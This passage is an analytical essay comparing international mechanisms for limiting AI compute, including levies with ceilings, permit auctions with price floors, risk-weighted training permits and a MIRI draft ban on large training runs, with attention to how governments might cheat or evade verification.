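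In Copeland's model, governments stop offsetting the tax once they also make a promise about total emissions, but he admits that such a promise closely resembles the emissions limit they chose a tax to avoid. He suggests treating the promise as grounds for a complaint rather than as a fixed quota, although very few countries have brought such complaints in trade.

Copeland expects enforcement to be harder for carbon than for trade. When one country breaks a trade promise, the country that loses sales has a reason to complain, but everyone shares the harm from extra emissions, so each government would rather leave the complaint to others. This free-riding seems less of a problem between the United States and China, which already watch each other's AI closely. Choosing a penalty is also awkward, because retaliating with more emissions hurts everyone, and retaliating by building more AI would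 be an arms race. Chip-making countries could instead refuse to sell to the offender, which might work well against a country that depends on imported chips but poorly against China.

### A levy with a ceiling, or permits with a floor

A levy can be combined with a promise to keep total compute under a ceiling. Suppose the levy should bring a country from 150 to 100, and the ceiling is 120. An honest country whose economy did unexpectedly well might end up at 115, which would break a cap of 100 but is allowed under the ceiling. If a government secretly returned 30 of the levy's 40 cents, compute could reach 137.5 without the ceiling, but only 120 with it.

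With a 10% undercount, though, the country could reach 133 and deliver only a third of what it promised. Lowering the ceiling to 110 would raise that share to 56%, but leave less room for unexpected increases that don't involve cheating. A plain cap of 100 delivers 78% under the same conditions. If the main worry is cheating, the ceiling provides most of the protection, and the levy is mainly useful for raising money and discouraging growth below the ceiling.

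The other combination starts from a cap and adds a minimum price. A government or an agency would auction permits to hold chips and refuse to sell them below that price. The European carbon market shows why a minimum price could be useful. As Christoph recounts in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, regulators handed out too many permits at first and the price crashed. They later tightened the cap, and emissions in the scheme have fallen by roughly 47%, though cheaper renewable power presumably helped.

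Suppose the cap is 100 units of compute, but demand for AI is so weak that the country would use only 95 even if permits were free. The cap alone would not reduce compute. If the minimum permit price adds 8 cents per chip-hour, compute falls to 85 units. The government could cancel that reduction with an 8-cent subsidy, just as it could cancel a levy. But however large the subsidy, the country could not exceed 100 units without breaking the agreement.

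The minimum price therefore matters when the cap is loose, which is also when a government can most easily offset it. It could still be worth having, because cheating gains a government only the difference between 85 and 100, and a government that complies collects some revenue and keeps a market going for when demand recovers.

### Free permits for efficient companies

Several authors have proposed permits or limits for AI to address very different dangers. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) want to reduce emissions and help small companies compete. They would limit only inference, the computing done when people use a model, because they fear a limit on training would hold back research.

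A governing body would give each company free permits every year according to the formula

permits = computing × benchmark × assistance factor

The benchmark is the power an efficient company needs for each operation, and the assistance factor lets the governing body favour or penalise particular companies. If a company does 100 units of computing, the benchmark is 0.9 and the factor is 1, it receives 90 permits. If it uses 1 unit of power for each unit of computing, it has to buy 10 more. If it cuts its power use to 0.8, it needs only 80 and can sell the other 10 or save them for a later year. Companies that exceeded their permits would face heavy penalties.

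Bornstein and Bedi prove that a company uses less computing under their scheme. In their model, a company weighs better performance against a cost of a for each operation, and its best amount of computing is

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

where k describes how quickly extra computing improves performance. With permits at a price of b, a + b replaces a. If k is 1 and permits add 20% to the cost, the company uses about 9% less. The permit price thus has the same effect as a levy of b.

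The proof treats the number of free permits as fixed, but the formula ties it to how much computing a company does. A company that does another 100 units of computing needs another 100 permits, and may later receive 90 free ones because its computing has grown. It would then pay for little more than a tenth of the increase. The scheme would reward companies for using less power per operation, but it might do little to discourage them from computing more, and the total could keep rising.

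That may be acceptable to someone who wants efficient data centres, but it would work poorly as a limit between rival states. A state could also easily use the assistance factor to help a national champion. With a factor of 1.5, the company in the example would receive 135 permits. Bornstein and Bedi would give permits away because they worry that companies would otherwise move abroad. An agreement among all the main AI countries would itself reduce that danger.

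### Cheaper permits for safer developers

Christoph's own proposal concerns training. A regulator would decide which runs are high-stakes, cap their total compute and auction tradeable permits. Independent evaluators would then set a risk multiplier for each developer. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need permits for 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP with a multiplier of 0.5, or 2 × 10²⁵ with a multiplier of 2. This improves on a cap that treats every operation alike, because developers would save money by making their models safer.

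The multiplier also gives governments a new way to offset the limit. If a country has permits for 100 units and its evaluators rate every developer at 0.5, its companies can do 200 units of computing. Even if foreign inspectors measured the computing perfectly, they would still have to argue about whether the models were that safe. Christoph suggests that groups of countries recognise each other's audits, but rival countries would probably need joint evaluators, or at least a minimum multiplier.

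Auditors would check runs at random, and penalties would increase for repeated violations. Suppose a developer can save $50 million by under-reporting a run, and auditors examine one run in ten and always detect under-reporting. The penalty has to exceed $500 million to make cheating unprofitable. If the regulator collected only a sixth of its fines, as European carbon regulators seem to have done, the penalty would have to exceed $3 billion. A government might be reluctant to collect that much from its country's leading developer.

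Christoph acknowledges that "compute is not harm" and that developers might split their work to stay under the thresholds. He also worries that governments could use the monitoring to spy on private companies. He sees the permits as one layer of regulation alongside evaluations and incident reports.

### Auctions between the superpowers

Plan A, the scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, is a recommendation, not a forecast. It would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until 2040. The project thinks it might otherwise arrive in 2030. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) describes the plan's permit system, in which countries would cap how many robots and how much compute they produce, and confine AI-run industry to special economic zones. Companies would bid for permits before building anything and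 could trade them afterwards. Each government would pay the revenue to its citizens as a dividend.

Growiec and colleagues consider this equivalent to a tax on compute and robots that pays for a basic income. The comparison is reasonable for working out who ends up with the money, but it is misleading if governments subsidise AI companies, because a subsidy can cancel a tax but makes a binding permit more expensive. They do point out that selling permits in advance makes evasion harder, especially if governments watch the zones closely.

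The dividend may matter as much as the auction. Growiec and colleagues calculate that a tax on compute reduces inequality if the government shares out the proceeds, and increases it if the proceeds subsidise AI. Voters who receive a yearly cheque also have a reason to object when a minister wants to give a favoured company free permits.

The tightness of the cap is less clear. In a summary of a podcast about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox describe a limit of one doubling a year, not fourfold growth. Over five years, yearly doubling allows 32-fold growth and yearly quadrupling 1,024-fold. The two figures may measure different things, since the fourfold limit applies to yearly production.

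Countries would also have to divide the cap between them. Freezing present shares would leave the United States with about seven times as much compute as China, while dividing the cap by population would give China about four times as much as the United States. Neither country would readily accept the other's preferred rule, and tradable permits don't help until governments have agreed on the division.

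The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A mostly gives governments information about each other and leaves the rules to whoever has more power. In the scenario, countries ban training methods that are "generally agreed to be unsafe by a majority of nations", with more weight given to more powerful nations. The objection is strong for the rules on training methods but weaker for the permits, because once governments have agreed on a number, inspectors can count chips to check compliance.

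Someone who had worked on the plan, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of it, suggested restricting the supply of compute more heavily and doing less to stop algorithmic progress. The commenter guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Limits on compute would be easier to verify than limits on research, but the guess depends on how much algorithms would improve without more compute, which is unsettled.

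### A ban on large training runs

The November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI is much stricter and uses no prices or tradable permits. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of peak speed, they would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only 18 days to reach 10²², the level above which a run would need approval.

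The ban would already have been restrictive when Scher and colleagues wrote it. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. The ban would still let people use existing models and let developers build specialised systems, such as those for self-driving cars.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Scher and colleagues want it to be small so it can change the thresholds quickly. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips, and intelligence agencies and police would help find undeclared ones. The United States and China would also each verify compliance independently, so neither would have to trust the other's inspectors or an international body. If a country outside the agreement worked towards superintelligence, members could start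 with diplomacy and sanctions, then take other steps to disrupt the work.

Subsidies could not raise the limit, because it applies to each training run regardless of cost. But enforcing it leaves much less room for error than enforcing a cap on a country's whole stock of chips. If inspectors miss 1% of the chips in the first example, a cap of 100 still delivers 98% of the promised restraint. But in a country with 1 million H100-equivalents, the missed 1% would be 10,000, enough for a secret training run to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three days.

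A government could also break the agreement openly. Because the chips would still exist, it could expel the inspectors and start a large training run before other countries had time to react. Scher and colleagues estimate that if countries decommissioned their chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against decommissioning so that people could keep using existing AI, and instead rely on other countries to respond in time.
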